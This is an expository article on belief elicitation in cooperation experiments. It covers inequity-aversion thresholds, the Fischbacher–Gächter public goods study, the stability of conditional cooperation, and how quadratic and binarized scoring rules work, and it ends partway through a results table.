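# Belief elicitation in cooperation experiments: separating pessimism about others from unwillingness to cooperate

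## Why a defection alone does not show unwillingness to cooperate

Participants in cooperation experiments may "defect", the economists' word for making the uncooperative move, for different reasons. Some will not give up money for a partner whatever the partner does. Others would gladly cooperate with someone who cooperated with them, but they defect because they expect the partner to take advantage. The choice alone does not distinguish the two groups, so experimenters use belief elicitation. They ask participants to predict what the others will do, often pay them for accuracy, and compare each prediction with the participant's own choice.

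Learning that most people cooperate might change a pessimist's behaviour, but it should not affect someone who would defect even against a player certain to cooperate. Economists developed belief elicitation in cooperation games with human subjects, and researchers have since begun asking language models the same questions in the same games.

### The three games

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate (the reward, R) and 1 if both defect (the punishment, P). If only one cooperates, the defector earns 5 (the temptation, T) and the cooperator earns 0 (the sucker's payoff, S). Any other payoffs with T > R > P > S also work. A player who cares only about her own money should defect, because she gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two such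 players earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of n players receives an endowment y and decides how much of it, g, to put into a common pot. Player i then earns

y − gᵢ + a(g₁ + … + gₙ),

where a, the share of the pot that goes to every player, lies between 1/n and 1. With four players and a share of 0.4, a token in the pot costs its owner 0.6 and brings the group 1.6. A free rider is a player who contributes nothing whatever the others contribute.

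In the trust game, an investor may send any part of a sum of money to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the transfer, usually by three, and the trustee decides how much to send back. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so an investor who expects a selfish trustee sends nothing. A small transfer is therefore as ambiguous as a defection, since the investor may be ungenerous or may expect little back. The trustee's choice is easier to interpret because she already knows what the investor did.

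### One move, two unknowns

A player's move depends on at least two things the experimenter cannot see. One is her cooperation preference, meaning how much she is willing to cooperate at each level of cooperation by others. The other is her first-order belief, meaning what she expects a co-player to do, stated as a probability or an amount. (A second-order belief is what she thinks the co-player expects *her* to do. It matters for people with guilt aversion, who dislike giving someone less than they think that person expected.) Her best response is the choice she most prefers given her belief, taking into account everything she cares about, including money. A conditional cooperator cooperates more the more others cooperate, so her best response changes with her belief, while a free rider's does not.

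A single observed move cannot identify both a player's aims and their beliefs about others. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, showed this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Experimenters had taken the many even splits in this game as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer by combining two aims (maximising one's own payoff, or maximising the product of both players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness) with three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Four of the six offer half, including two selfish proposers who do so because they fear a refusal. A selfish proposer who thinks that even tiny offers have a 50% chance of being accepted offers only a quarter.

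Economists have usually dealt with this problem by assuming that players' beliefs are correct and inferring their preferences from their choices. Manski finds the assumption implausible, since a player trying to work out how other people behave faces the same problem of inference as the economist. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, asked 377 ultimatum proposers from a representative Dutch panel how many people out of 100 would accept each of eight possible splits of 10 euros. The answers differed substantially from the real acceptance rates, and a model that used these stated beliefs fitted the proposers' offers better than one that assumed correct beliefs. In the same study, proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance also minded less about ending up with less than the other player, so beliefs and preferences may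 be correlated.

A player who defects may be willing to cooperate but correctly expect the others to defect. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collected the final rounds of a dozen public goods experiments with 1,042 subjects and found that 73 percent contributed nothing. That figure cannot be read as the share of selfish people, because in the paper's model one selfish player can be enough to stop a whole group from contributing. In a group of four where each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to every member, a single selfish player rules out every equilibrium with positive contributions (an equilibrium is a situation in which everyone best-responds to everyone else). The other three may care a good deal about fairness, but they contribute nothing because they know there is a free rider in the group and correctly expect no one else to contribute.

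A cooperative move is hardly clearer evidence of a player's motives, because selfish players may cooperate too. *Translucent Players* (2014) analyses selfish players who suspect that a partner may detect a planned defection and respond by defecting too. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, such a player cooperates when the probability of detection, times the probability that the partner cooperates, times b, is at least c.

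### A player who needs more than 0.8

In the two-player version of Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player's utility is her own payoff, minus a weight α times the amount by which she trails her partner, minus a weight β times the amount by which she leads. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, since most people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

Suppose a player puts a weight of 0.6 on both being ahead and being behind, and plays a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to her and mutual defection 1, because neither creates inequality. If she defects and the other player cooperates, she earns 5 to his 0, and being 5 ahead lowers her utility by 0.6 × 5 = 3, to 2. If she cooperates and he defects, she earns 0 to his 5, and being 5 behind lowers her utility by 3, to −3.

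Let q be the probability she assigns to her partner cooperating. Then:

- cooperating is worth 3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 3;
- defecting is worth 2q + (1 − q) = q + 1.

A player who values mutual cooperation at 3 and exploiting a cooperator at 2 may still defect. If she believes the other player will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q − 3 to her and defecting is worth q + 1, so she cooperates only if q is above 0.8. At q = 0.7, cooperating is worth 1.2 and defecting 1.7, so she defects. A selfish player with the same belief also defects, because cooperating is worth 2.1 to him and defecting 3.8. An observer who sees only their moves cannot tell which of them prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator.

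The figure of 0.8 belongs to these weights and payoffs. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, a theory paper on beliefs about other people's altruism, gives the condition for any prisoner's dilemma. An inequity-averse player cooperates when

qβ − (1 − q)α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / (T − S).

A player cooperates if the discomfort of being ahead that she avoids (weighted by β), minus the discomfort of being behind that she risks (weighted by α), exceeds the money she expects to lose by cooperating, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose β is below 0.4 defects even if she is certain that the other player will cooperate. A player with a β of 0.6 and an α of 4, the largest α that Fehr and Schmidt assume for anyone, is willing to cooperate in principle, but only if she thinks the other player will cooperate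 with a probability of at least about 0.95.

### What a stated belief adds, and what it leaves out

Suppose the experimenter now asks the players for a prediction, called a stated belief, and they answer honestly. If both the selfish player and the player with weights of 0.6 report 0.9, the selfish player defects and the other cooperates (2.4 against 1.9). A defection at 0.9 therefore rules out the player with weights of 0.6, but not every willing player, since the one who needs 0.95 also defects there. If the first two players both report 0.7, both defect, and the experimenter still cannot tell them apart.

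A defection doesn't show what the player would do if she held a different belief about her partner. An experimenter can find out with the strategy method, which asks her in advance what she would do against each possible move of the partner and makes one of the answers count. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the selfish player still defects and the inequity-averse player cooperates. Combined with a stated belief of 0.7, the inequity-averse player's answer makes pessimism a good explanation of her defection in the game itself.

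Willingness to cooperate does not always take the conditional form, though. In Hashidate's main model a player values her own payoff plus some fraction of her partner's. She cooperates when that fraction is at least

[q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)],

the expected cost to herself divided by the expected gain to her partner. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 this comes to (1 + q)/(4 − q), which *rises* with q, from 0.25 when she is sure of a defector to 0.67 when she is sure of a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector costs her 1 and gives him 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator costs 2 and gives 3. An altruist who values her partner's money at half her own will thus cooperate at any belief up to two thirds and defect when she is more hopeful than that. Optimism is what makes her defect.

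| Player | Believes 0.5 | Believes 0.7 | Believes 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | defects | defects | defects |
| Inequity-averse (both weights 0.6) | defects | defects | cooperates |
| Altruist (weight 0.5) | cooperates | defects | defects |

At 0.7 all three players make the same choice, and at 0.9 the altruist makes the same choice as an egoist. We can identify a player only from the whole row, but an ordinary experiment, with one move and one prediction, observes a single cell.

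Whether optimism about others makes an altruist more or less likely to cooperate depends on the payoffs. When T − R is smaller than P − S, so that the fear of exploitation outweighs the temptation to exploit, the altruism required for cooperation falls as q rises, and altruists become conditional cooperators too. Hashidate works through a case with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2 and a population whose altruism weights are spread evenly between one third and 1. It has two symmetric equilibria, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does, and every player's belief is correct in both. A researcher who saw only the session without cooperation could not tell these people from egoists.

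Comparing several games does not remove the ambiguity either. Hashidate cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which the cooperation rate rose from 23 to 60 percent as the reward for mutual cooperation increased from 3 to 6, with the other payoffs fixed. A larger reward means a player needs less altruism to cooperate, given the same belief about what the other player will do. It may also make players more optimistic that others will cooperate, and the cooperation rates alone do not show how much of the increase came from each effect.

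Hashidate's account has another unknown, how far a player trusts her own estimate. A player who doubts her estimate acts on a more pessimistic one. If two inequity-averse players both report 0.85, the less confident one might still defect because she acts as if the figure were below 0.8. Hashidate suggests comparing people with the same measured altruism and the same stated belief but different confidence, and predicts that the more confident will cooperate more. But pessimism makes cooperation more attractive to the altruist in the table, so by Hashidate's own cutoff formula, doubt should make her more likely to cooperate.

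This reasoning takes stated beliefs at face value, which can be a mistake for several reasons. Players may answer carelessly or untruthfully, so many experimenters pay them by a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment according to the prediction and the actual outcome. Payment can lead to hedging, in which a player adjusts her prediction or her move so that a loss on one is offset by a gain on the other. Asking the question may change how people play (contamination). A player with no settled view of her partner may base one on her own inclination (projection), or make one up afterwards to excuse what she did. She may also fail to act on a belief she does hold. And if hopeful people also tend to be generous, predictions will correlate with choices even where they did not cause them.

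## A public goods experiment that measured preferences and beliefs separately

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) combined stated beliefs with the strategy method in a single experiment to explain why contributions in repeated public goods games start fairly high and then fall. Players might grow pessimistic about one another. Or they might be willing to give only part of what they expect others to give, in which case average contributions would fall even if nobody started out pessimistic.

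The 140 participants were Zurich undergraduates from subjects other than economics. They played a linear public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each. Every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member, so four players who kept everything earned 20 each, and four who gave everything earned 32 each. Nobody could start until everyone in the session had correctly answered ten control questions about these payoffs.

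### The contribution table

To measure preferences, the two economists used a version of the strategy method that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, designed for this game. Each participant first chooses an "unconditional contribution" without knowing what the others are giving. She then fills in a 21-row table with how much she would give for each possible average contribution of the other three members, rounded to a whole token from 0 to 20.

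When everybody has finished, one participant rolls a four-sided die to pick one member of every group. The table determines that member's contribution, and the other three give their unconditional contributions. Fischbacher and Gächter's *Web Appendix for "Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding"* includes an example that participants read beforehand. In it, the other three give 0, 2 and 4 tokens, so the picked member contributes whatever she entered for an average of 2. If she entered 1, the pot holds 7 tokens, each member receives 2.8 from it, and she ends up with 21.8. If she entered 19, the pot holds 25, each member receives 10, and she ends up with 11.

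The scheme is incentive-compatible because at most one of a participant's 21 entries takes effect, and only if the others have given the amount in that row. Her entries cannot influence the other three, who choose without seeing them. Her best answer in every row is therefore the amount she would want to give if the others gave that much. An egoist enters 21 zeros, and a conditional cooperator enters amounts that rise with the others' contributions. Neither has to guess what the others will give, because each row specifies their contribution. Participants also knew they would do this only once, so a rising table could not be an attempt to build a reputation.

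The unconditional contribution is a less clean measure. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish player might give something if she expects the picked member to be a conditional cooperator who will respond to a higher average. She loses by doing this if that member matches the average one for one. An extra token raises the average of the three by a third of a token, the matcher adds that third, and she gets back 0.4 × 1⅓, or about 0.53 of a token. Yet the 13 participants in the 2001 experiment who had entered only zeros gave 2 tokens on average in the unconditional choice. Some may have hoped for a more generous response, and others may not have thought it through.

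### Ten rounds with paid predictions

The same 140 people also played ten rounds of the ordinary game, without a table. The computer formed new groups at random each round, and players could not recognise anyone they had met before. In every round each player chose a contribution and estimated the average contribution of the other three. An exact estimate earned 3 points, an error of one token 2 points and an error of two tokens 1 point. Larger errors earned nothing. A point was worth 7 centimes, so an exact estimate earned 21 centimes, compared with 1.40 francs for keeping all 20 tokens. Fischbacher and Gächter kept the prize small to discourage hedging. After each round players learned their group's total contribution.

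Three sessions began with the table and three with the ten rounds. Participants heard about the second task only after finishing the first.

After both tasks, the experimenter can look up each stated belief in the player's own table to find a "predicted contribution". If a player expects the others to give 8 tokens on average and her entry for 8 is 5, her predicted contribution is 5. Suppose two players contribute nothing in some round, and both expect the others to give nothing. One entered 8 tokens for an average of 8, and the other entered zero in every row. Only the first would have contributed if she had expected the others to give 8, so pessimism explains her choice but not the other player's.

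### Which players would match the others

Fischbacher and Gächter sorted the tables by the rules of the 2001 experiment:

- 55 percent of participants were conditional cooperators;
- 23 percent were free riders, with zeros in all 21 rows;
- 12 percent were "triangle" contributors, who gave more as the others gave more, up to a point, and then less;
- 10 percent fitted none of these patterns.

Few of the conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Only 13 of the 140 participants had tables with the slope and average of someone who does. In the 2001 experiment, only 12 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the others' average contribution, a pattern Fischbacher and colleagues called conditional cooperation with a "self-serving bias".

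The tables' slopes and average entries did not differ detectably between people who filled them in after playing ten rounds and people who filled them in before playing any, so watching contributions fall did not visibly change what participants said they would do.

Players' tables had a positive but moderate correlation with how they played. Those with steeper tables responded more strongly to their stated beliefs in the ten rounds (a rank correlation of 0.39), and those with higher average entries contributed more (0.40). Around 14 percent of players gave nothing in any of the ten rounds, while 23 percent had tables that were all zeros.

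### How beliefs changed from round to round

Contributions and stated beliefs fell together in all six sessions, and average contributions were almost always below average beliefs. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated how a player arrives at her new belief:

beliefₜ = 0.415 × others' contributionₜ₋₁ + 0.569 × beliefₜ₋₁ + 0.118.

A player who expected 8 tokens and then saw the others give 5 would next expect about 6.7. The weights on the old belief and the latest observation add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the new belief is in effect a weighted average of the two.

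The equation also accounts for nearly all of the downward trend in beliefs. Beliefs fell by 0.76 tokens a round, but once the regression included the previous belief and the previous observation, the remaining trend was 0.08 tokens a round and no longer statistically significant. Players updated their beliefs in about the same way in the first five rounds as in the last five.

### Why beliefs matter even after the table

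If the tables had captured preferences perfectly, a regression of actual contributions on predicted contributions and beliefs would give predictions a weight of 1 and beliefs a weight of 0, because the predictions already take beliefs into account. The estimated weights were quite different.

| Players and rounds | Weight on predicted contribution | Weight on stated belief | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
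| All players, all rounds | 0.242 | 0.666 | −0.473 |
| Without the unclassifiable 10 percent | 0.443 | 0.545 | −0.318 |
| Same players, rounds 1–5 | 0.385 | 0.582 | −0.204 |
| Same players, rounds 6–10 | 0.614 | 0.376 | −0.116 |

Removing the players whose tables made no sense nearly doubled the weight on the table's prediction, which suggests that confusion caused some of the shortfall. Belief still carried more than half the total weight. The two weights then sum to 0.988, so a typical player gave an amount between her table entry and her belief. Most table entries are below perfect matching, which means giving exactly what one expects others to give. For example, if a player expects 8 and her table entry for 8 is 4, the equation without the unclassifiable players has her giving about 5.8. People were therefore more cooperative in actual play than their tables implied, especially in the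 early rounds.

Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some players gave extra to keep others optimistic and contributing, even though the groups changed every round. The move towards the table in rounds 6 to 10 fits this, since encouraging others is worth less when few rounds remain. Noise could also explain the result. If predicted contributions measure preferences imperfectly, the regression would give them too little weight and shift part of their influence to beliefs, which are related to them by construction. Beliefs would also pick up extra weight if players partly based them on what they already meant to give (projection). The regressions cannot separate these explanations, which have different implications for pessimism. If players were trying to keep others optimistic, their beliefs did drive the extra giving, whereas under projection some of the influence runs from intended giving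 to beliefs.

### What makes contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds to find out why contributions declined, replacing real behaviour with hypothetical behaviour one piece at a time. The simulated players started with the participants' contributions and beliefs from round 1 and met in the same groups. In each round, they formed a belief about others' contributions and then contributed.

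Players formed beliefs either by following the estimated equation or by naively expecting the others to repeat their contributions from the previous round. They either contributed exactly what they expected from the others (perfect matching), followed the participants' real tables, or all used the same average table.

The simulation that combines perfect matching with the estimated beliefs tests for growing pessimism. If players became more pessimistic on their own, beliefs and contributions would both fall in this simulation, but they hardly changed. When everyone contributes what they expect others to contribute, the average belief and the average contribution in a round are equal, so the next round's average belief is 0.984 times that amount plus 0.118. Starting at 8 tokens, the average is still about 7.9 after nine more rounds. Even without the constant, and taking 0.984 literally, it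 would fall by no more than 14 percent.

With the real tables, simulated contributions fell under both belief rules. They fell much faster than in the laboratory when beliefs were naive, and about as fast when beliefs followed the estimated equation. In the second case, a regression of actual on simulated contributions gave a slope of 1.002. This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation's weights were estimated from the same participants' choices. The contrast with perfect matching is stronger evidence, because contributions stay up there even though beliefs follow the same equation.

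The average table makes the mechanism easy to follow by hand. Fitted as a straight line, it is

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' contribution.

If everyone follows this line and naively expects the last round's average to repeat, an average of 8 tokens leads to 0.956 + 3.4, or 4.36, in the next round, then to 2.81 and 2.15. Each round closes more than half of the remaining distance to 1.66, the only level at which people following the line contribute exactly what they expect from others. Perfect matchers who started at 8 would stay there. The last column below combines the same line with the estimated belief equation for players who all begin by expecting 8.

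| Round | Perfect matching, naive beliefs | Average table, naive beliefs | Average table, estimated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.36 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.81 | 3.71 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.15 | 3.22 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.87 | 2.87 |
| Long run | 8 | 1.66 | 1.82 |

Slow updating delays the fall in contributions because players stay optimistic for a while despite contrary evidence, but it has little effect on how much they eventually contribute.

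In Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations, replacing everyone's individual table with the average one made little difference until the last few rounds, when contributions levelled off instead of continuing to fall. They conclude that differences between people matter surprisingly little, and that free riders only speed up a decline that would happen without them. Rough arithmetic supports this. Removing the free riders' zeros raises the average line to about 1.24 + 0.55 × others' contribution. A group that follows this line and starts at 8 would contribute 5.65, 4.35 and 3.64 in the next three rounds, approaching about 2.8. Its contributions stay higher than they would with free riders, but still fall by more than half.

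So cooperation declined because most people matched others imperfectly, and beliefs fell because contributions did. The fall in beliefs was still necessary for the decline, since contributions would have stayed the same if players had ignored what they saw. A conditional cooperator who gives almost nothing in round ten is therefore pessimistic with good reason, but she would also have given less than the others at most levels of their contributions. Only 23 percent of the Zurich tables contained nothing but zeros, compared with the 73 percent of players who gave nothing in Fehr and Schmidt's final rounds, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

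### How the type shares held up

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, gathered 17 replications of the 2001 experiment, with more than 7,000 participants. The replications had classified players by different criteria, so Thöni and Volk wrote new ones based on the correlation between a player's entries and the others' average contribution. Conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but hardly anyone gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did. The shares of the less common types vary more from place to place. Herrmann and Thöni (2009), in *Measuring conditional cooperation*, found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland, but a different mix of the other types.

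Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, applied Thöni and Volk's criteria to 232 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They found far more conditional cooperators than the Zurich experiments had.

| Experiment | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Triangle | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
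| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 | 79% | 14% | 3% | 4% |

The new criteria and the new population changed together, so the table does not show which of them raised the share.

Eichenseer and Moser also had the same people play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second mover states what she would do if the first mover cooperated and if he defected. This time 34 percent were selfish, meaning they would defect either way. Of those 78 people, only 27 had entered all zeros in the contribution table, while 44 counted as conditional cooperators there. The two measures agreed much better for conditional cooperators, as 93 percent of those who cooperated only with cooperators in the dilemma were also conditional cooperators in the table.

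Eichenseer and Moser suspect that some selfish people may not understand the longer task and may fill in rising numbers because that looks like the expected answer. If so, the table undercounts people unwilling to cooperate. But the dilemma is also a cruder measure, because someone who would give back 8 tokens for 20 can say so in the table but must return everything or nothing in the dilemma. Their data lend some support to this second explanation. They also used a clustering method to group similar tables, which separated strong conditional cooperators, who match one for one, from weak ones, who give less. Almost 80 percent of the strong group cooperated conditionally in the dilemma, compared with half of the weak group.

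Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) report that the clustering method puts 38.8 percent of participants in the strong group, whose tables match the others' contributions exactly or almost exactly. There may therefore be more strict matchers than the Zurich count of 13 in 140 suggests, although that count included only exact matches. Contributions would still decline in mixed groups, because the trend depends on the group's average response. They should not decline in a group made up only of strong matchers. Consistent with this, cooperation tends to stay high to the end when experimenters put cooperative players together.

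A contribution table also measures willingness to cooperate under only one set of payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), participants played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and few cooperated conditionally in all eight. Conditional cooperation was more common when the second mover gained less by defecting and the first mover lost more from it. In a second study with 64 games, most participants put a positive weight on other people's payoffs. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation depends on the payoffs and these preferences and is not a fixed trait. The Zurich shares thus describe how people respond when contributing a token costs them 0.6, and a different return would probably change some participants' types.

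### Whether the preferences themselves change

The whole Zurich analysis depends on a player's contribution table staying the same while her beliefs change. If people also become less willing to cooperate as they play, a defection in round ten may reflect unwillingness, even in someone who started as a conditional cooperator.

There is decent evidence that preferences are stable in the short run. After the 2001 experiment, participants filled in the table again as a hypothetical exercise and gave almost the same answers. In *Use of data on planned contributions and stated beliefs*, Conte and Levati (2011) studied 480 students in Jena who played 15 rounds in changing pairs. Many of the students planned their contribution for the next round and predicted what their next partner would do. Once Conte and Levati controlled for beliefs, the plans were good indicators of the students' preferences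 and later contributions.

Other studies found that the overall distribution of types stayed about the same while many individuals changed type. Muller and colleagues measured conditional types in each of five rounds, and almost two thirds of participants changed type at some point. Volk and colleagues measured people three times over five months, and nearly half changed type at least once.

Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, tested the assumption most directly. They asked 134 people in Trento for a full set of conditional choices in each of ten rounds. Each player had 100 tokens and could pass none, half or all of them to a partner, who received three times the amount. Before choosing, participants predicted their partner's choices, for money. In the first round, about two thirds were conditional cooperators. Only 30 percent of those who started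 as exact matchers were still mostly matching exactly in the last five rounds, while 77 percent of those who started out selfish stayed selfish. Many matchers became unconditional defectors, and almost nobody went the other way.

Beliefs explained part of the change. People who expected others to reward a high transfer were more likely to be conditional cooperators themselves. But when Andreozzi and colleagues controlled for beliefs, the odds of choosing a conditionally cooperative strategy still fell by about 16 percent a round. They also told some participants how their partner would have responded to each possible transfer. If people had been giving up on reciprocity because they learned how many others were selfish, this information should have sped up the decline, but it did not.

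The Zurich sessions seem at first to conflict with this, since participants there filled in similar tables whether they did so before playing or after ten rounds. Andreozzi and colleagues point to practice as the likely difference. Their participants chose a response to cooperation every round and saw what it earned, whereas the Zurich players filled in the table only once. The repetition may have taught selfish people that returning a stranger's favour only costs money, in which case the early tables overstated the willingness to cooperate. It may also have encouraged people to cooperate strategically while they might still meet the same partner again, and to stop near the end. In that case, the conditional choices in the early rounds were partly about reputation and did not measure preferences cleanly.

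The learning account has a longer history. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* describes learning and disappointed conditional cooperation as the two main competing explanations of falling contributions. Supporters of the learning account point out that some people cooperate as much with computers as with humans, and that some adjust their contributions to random numbers. Such people would look like conditional cooperators in a contribution table without caring about anyone else's payoff. However, Fischbacher and Gächter cite an earlier experiment by Andreoni in which contributions recovered after a restart, which should not have happened if players had simply learned to free ride.

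Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) found a different source of change in the field, which they identify as fading motivation. In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, they followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took out loans in groups, and all members lost access to further credit if their group failed to repay in full. Groups paid less of each instalment on time as a loan went on, then recovered by about 4 percentage points at the start of the next loan, when staff reminded them of their responsibilities. This recovery happened even though the members were largely the same and the incentives had not changed, and it wore off faster each time. Sabin and colleagues base their explanation partly on borrowers' accounts of becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying", and they reject learning and strategic play as explanations.

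If they are right, willingness to cooperate itself rises and falls, and a table filled in once cannot show those changes. But a restart could also make people more optimistic about one another, and the lender recorded payments only for whole groups. Without each borrower's contributions and predictions, we cannot tell renewed willingness from renewed optimism.

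## Scoring rules and whether people answer them truthfully

Paying for predictions, as the Zurich experiment did, helps the researcher only if the payment rule is incentive-compatible, as the contribution table was, so that a player does best by reporting what she really expects. Formulas with this property date from 1950. Experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether participants respond to them as the theory assumes.

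The wording of a belief question affects what the researcher has to pay for. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy distinguishes two ways of asking about cooperation. "What fraction of your opponents cooperated?" can have any answer from 0 to 1, so a player's belief about it is a whole distribution, and the researcher has to decide whether to pay for its mean, its median or its most likely value. "What is the probability that a randomly chosen opponent cooperated?" concerns an event that either happened or did not, so a single number p describes the belief completely and the arithmetic is simpler.

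### Paying for the squared error

Suppose a player reports a probability q that her co-player will cooperate, and a simple rule pays her q dollars if he cooperates and 1 − q dollars if he defects. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 dollars from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 dollars from reporting 1. Any player whose belief is above one half maximizes her expected payment by reporting 1 instead of her true belief.

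The quadratic scoring rule, which Brier proposed in 1950, subtracts the squared error instead. The player receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the co-player cooperates and 1 − q² if he defects. If her true belief is p, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term contains her report. That term is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so her expected payoff is highest when she reports her true belief, and a misreport lowers it by the square of its distance from that belief.

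This assumes that the player cares only about her average earnings. For a player who believes her co-player will cooperate with probability 0.7, an honest report pays 91 cents if he cooperates and 51 cents if he defects, or 79 cents on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 cents whatever he does. A player who dislikes risk may report 0.5, giving up 4 cents on average to avoid the uncertainty.

More generally, if u is the player's utility of money and u′ is the extra utility she gets from a little more of it, her best report satisfies

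q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(1 − (1 − q)²) / u′(1 − q²)].

When a player's report q is above one half, she is paid more if the other player cooperates. A risk-averse player values extra money less when she already has more, so her best report is below her true belief p. For beliefs below one half, her best report is above her belief for the same reason. A player whose utility is the square root of her payment reports about 0.65 when she believes 0.7, and about 0.83 when she believes 0.9. A researcher who sees a report of 0.83 cannot tell whether the player is risk-averse and believes 0.9 or is risk-neutral and believes 0.83.

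Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, keep the scoring rule and correct the reports. Participants report some probabilities that the experimenter has already told them, and the experimenter uses their errors to adjust their other answers. This requires extra questions for every participant. Healy traces two simpler remedies to Savage, who worked out the general theory of scoring rules in 1971. The experimenter can keep payments small, since few people are very cautious over a dollar, or pay participants in chances of winning a prize.

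### Paying in chances of winning

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, turned the second remedy into a general procedure. The player reports q and the co-player moves. The experimenter computes the squared error, which is (1 − q)² after cooperation and q² after defection, and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the error is smaller than the number, the player wins a fixed prize, say 8 dollars. Otherwise she gets a smaller prize or nothing. Her chance of winning the fixed prize is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² after cooperation and 1 − q² after defection. These are the same two expressions as before, but they are now probabilities instead of dollar amounts.

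Risk attitude drops out because only two outcomes are possible. If P is the player's overall chance of winning, her expected utility is

u(0) + P × [u(8) − u(0)].

This rises with P for anyone who prefers 8 dollars to nothing, however cautious she is. She therefore wants the largest P, and by the algebra above she gets it by reporting honestly. For a player who believes her co-player will cooperate with probability 0.7, the chances are as follows.

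| Report | Chance of winning if he cooperates | Chance of winning if he defects | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If a participant believes her partner has a 70 percent chance of cooperating but reports 50 percent, her overall chance of winning an 8-dollar prize falls from 79 to 75 percent, which costs her 32 cents on average. But her chance of winning if he defects rises from 51 to 75 percent. Reporting 60 percent costs her only 8 cents on average.

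A different scoring rule would not help much, because Healy shows that any incentive-compatible rule must offer this kind of trade. At a true belief of 0.9, a player who lowers her report slightly must gain nine points in the unlikely case for every point she loses in the likely one. At any other rate, she would do better by misreporting. Healy also shows that among rules that reward players with chances of a prize, the quadratic rule has the largest minimum penalty for small misreports, so every other rule penalizes them less at some beliefs.

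The binarized rule also adds a step for the player, who has to weight the two winning chances by her own belief and add them up. Economists call this reducing a compound lottery. Early results were encouraging. Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule than under the quadratic rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found that paying people in chances of winning made them answer the quadratic rule as if they were indifferent to risk.

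### Reporting a number already on the screen

Nobody can check whether a participant truthfully reports what she expects from a stranger. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, avoided this problem by asking participants to report a probability they had just been given.

Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the probability that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one, which was 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8. They then reported the chance that the chosen urn was red. Anyone who understood the question and wanted the 8-dollar prize only had to repeat the number. In each of ten periods, participants made this guess and then two more after seeing balls from the chosen urn. All of them faced the binarized scoring rule and read that the most accurate guess gave the largest chance of winning.

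Each treatment had about 60 participants, and the treatments differed in what else participants learned. In the first, participants moved a slider and saw the two winning chances for each report they considered. The second added a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The third showed no figures. The fourth gave a short verbal description of how the random draw decided the prize, also without figures. Danz and colleagues counted any report that differed from the known probability as false.

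| What participants learned | False reports, probability of 0.5 | False reports, other probabilities | False reports towards one half, other probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning chances for each report | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Winning chances and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
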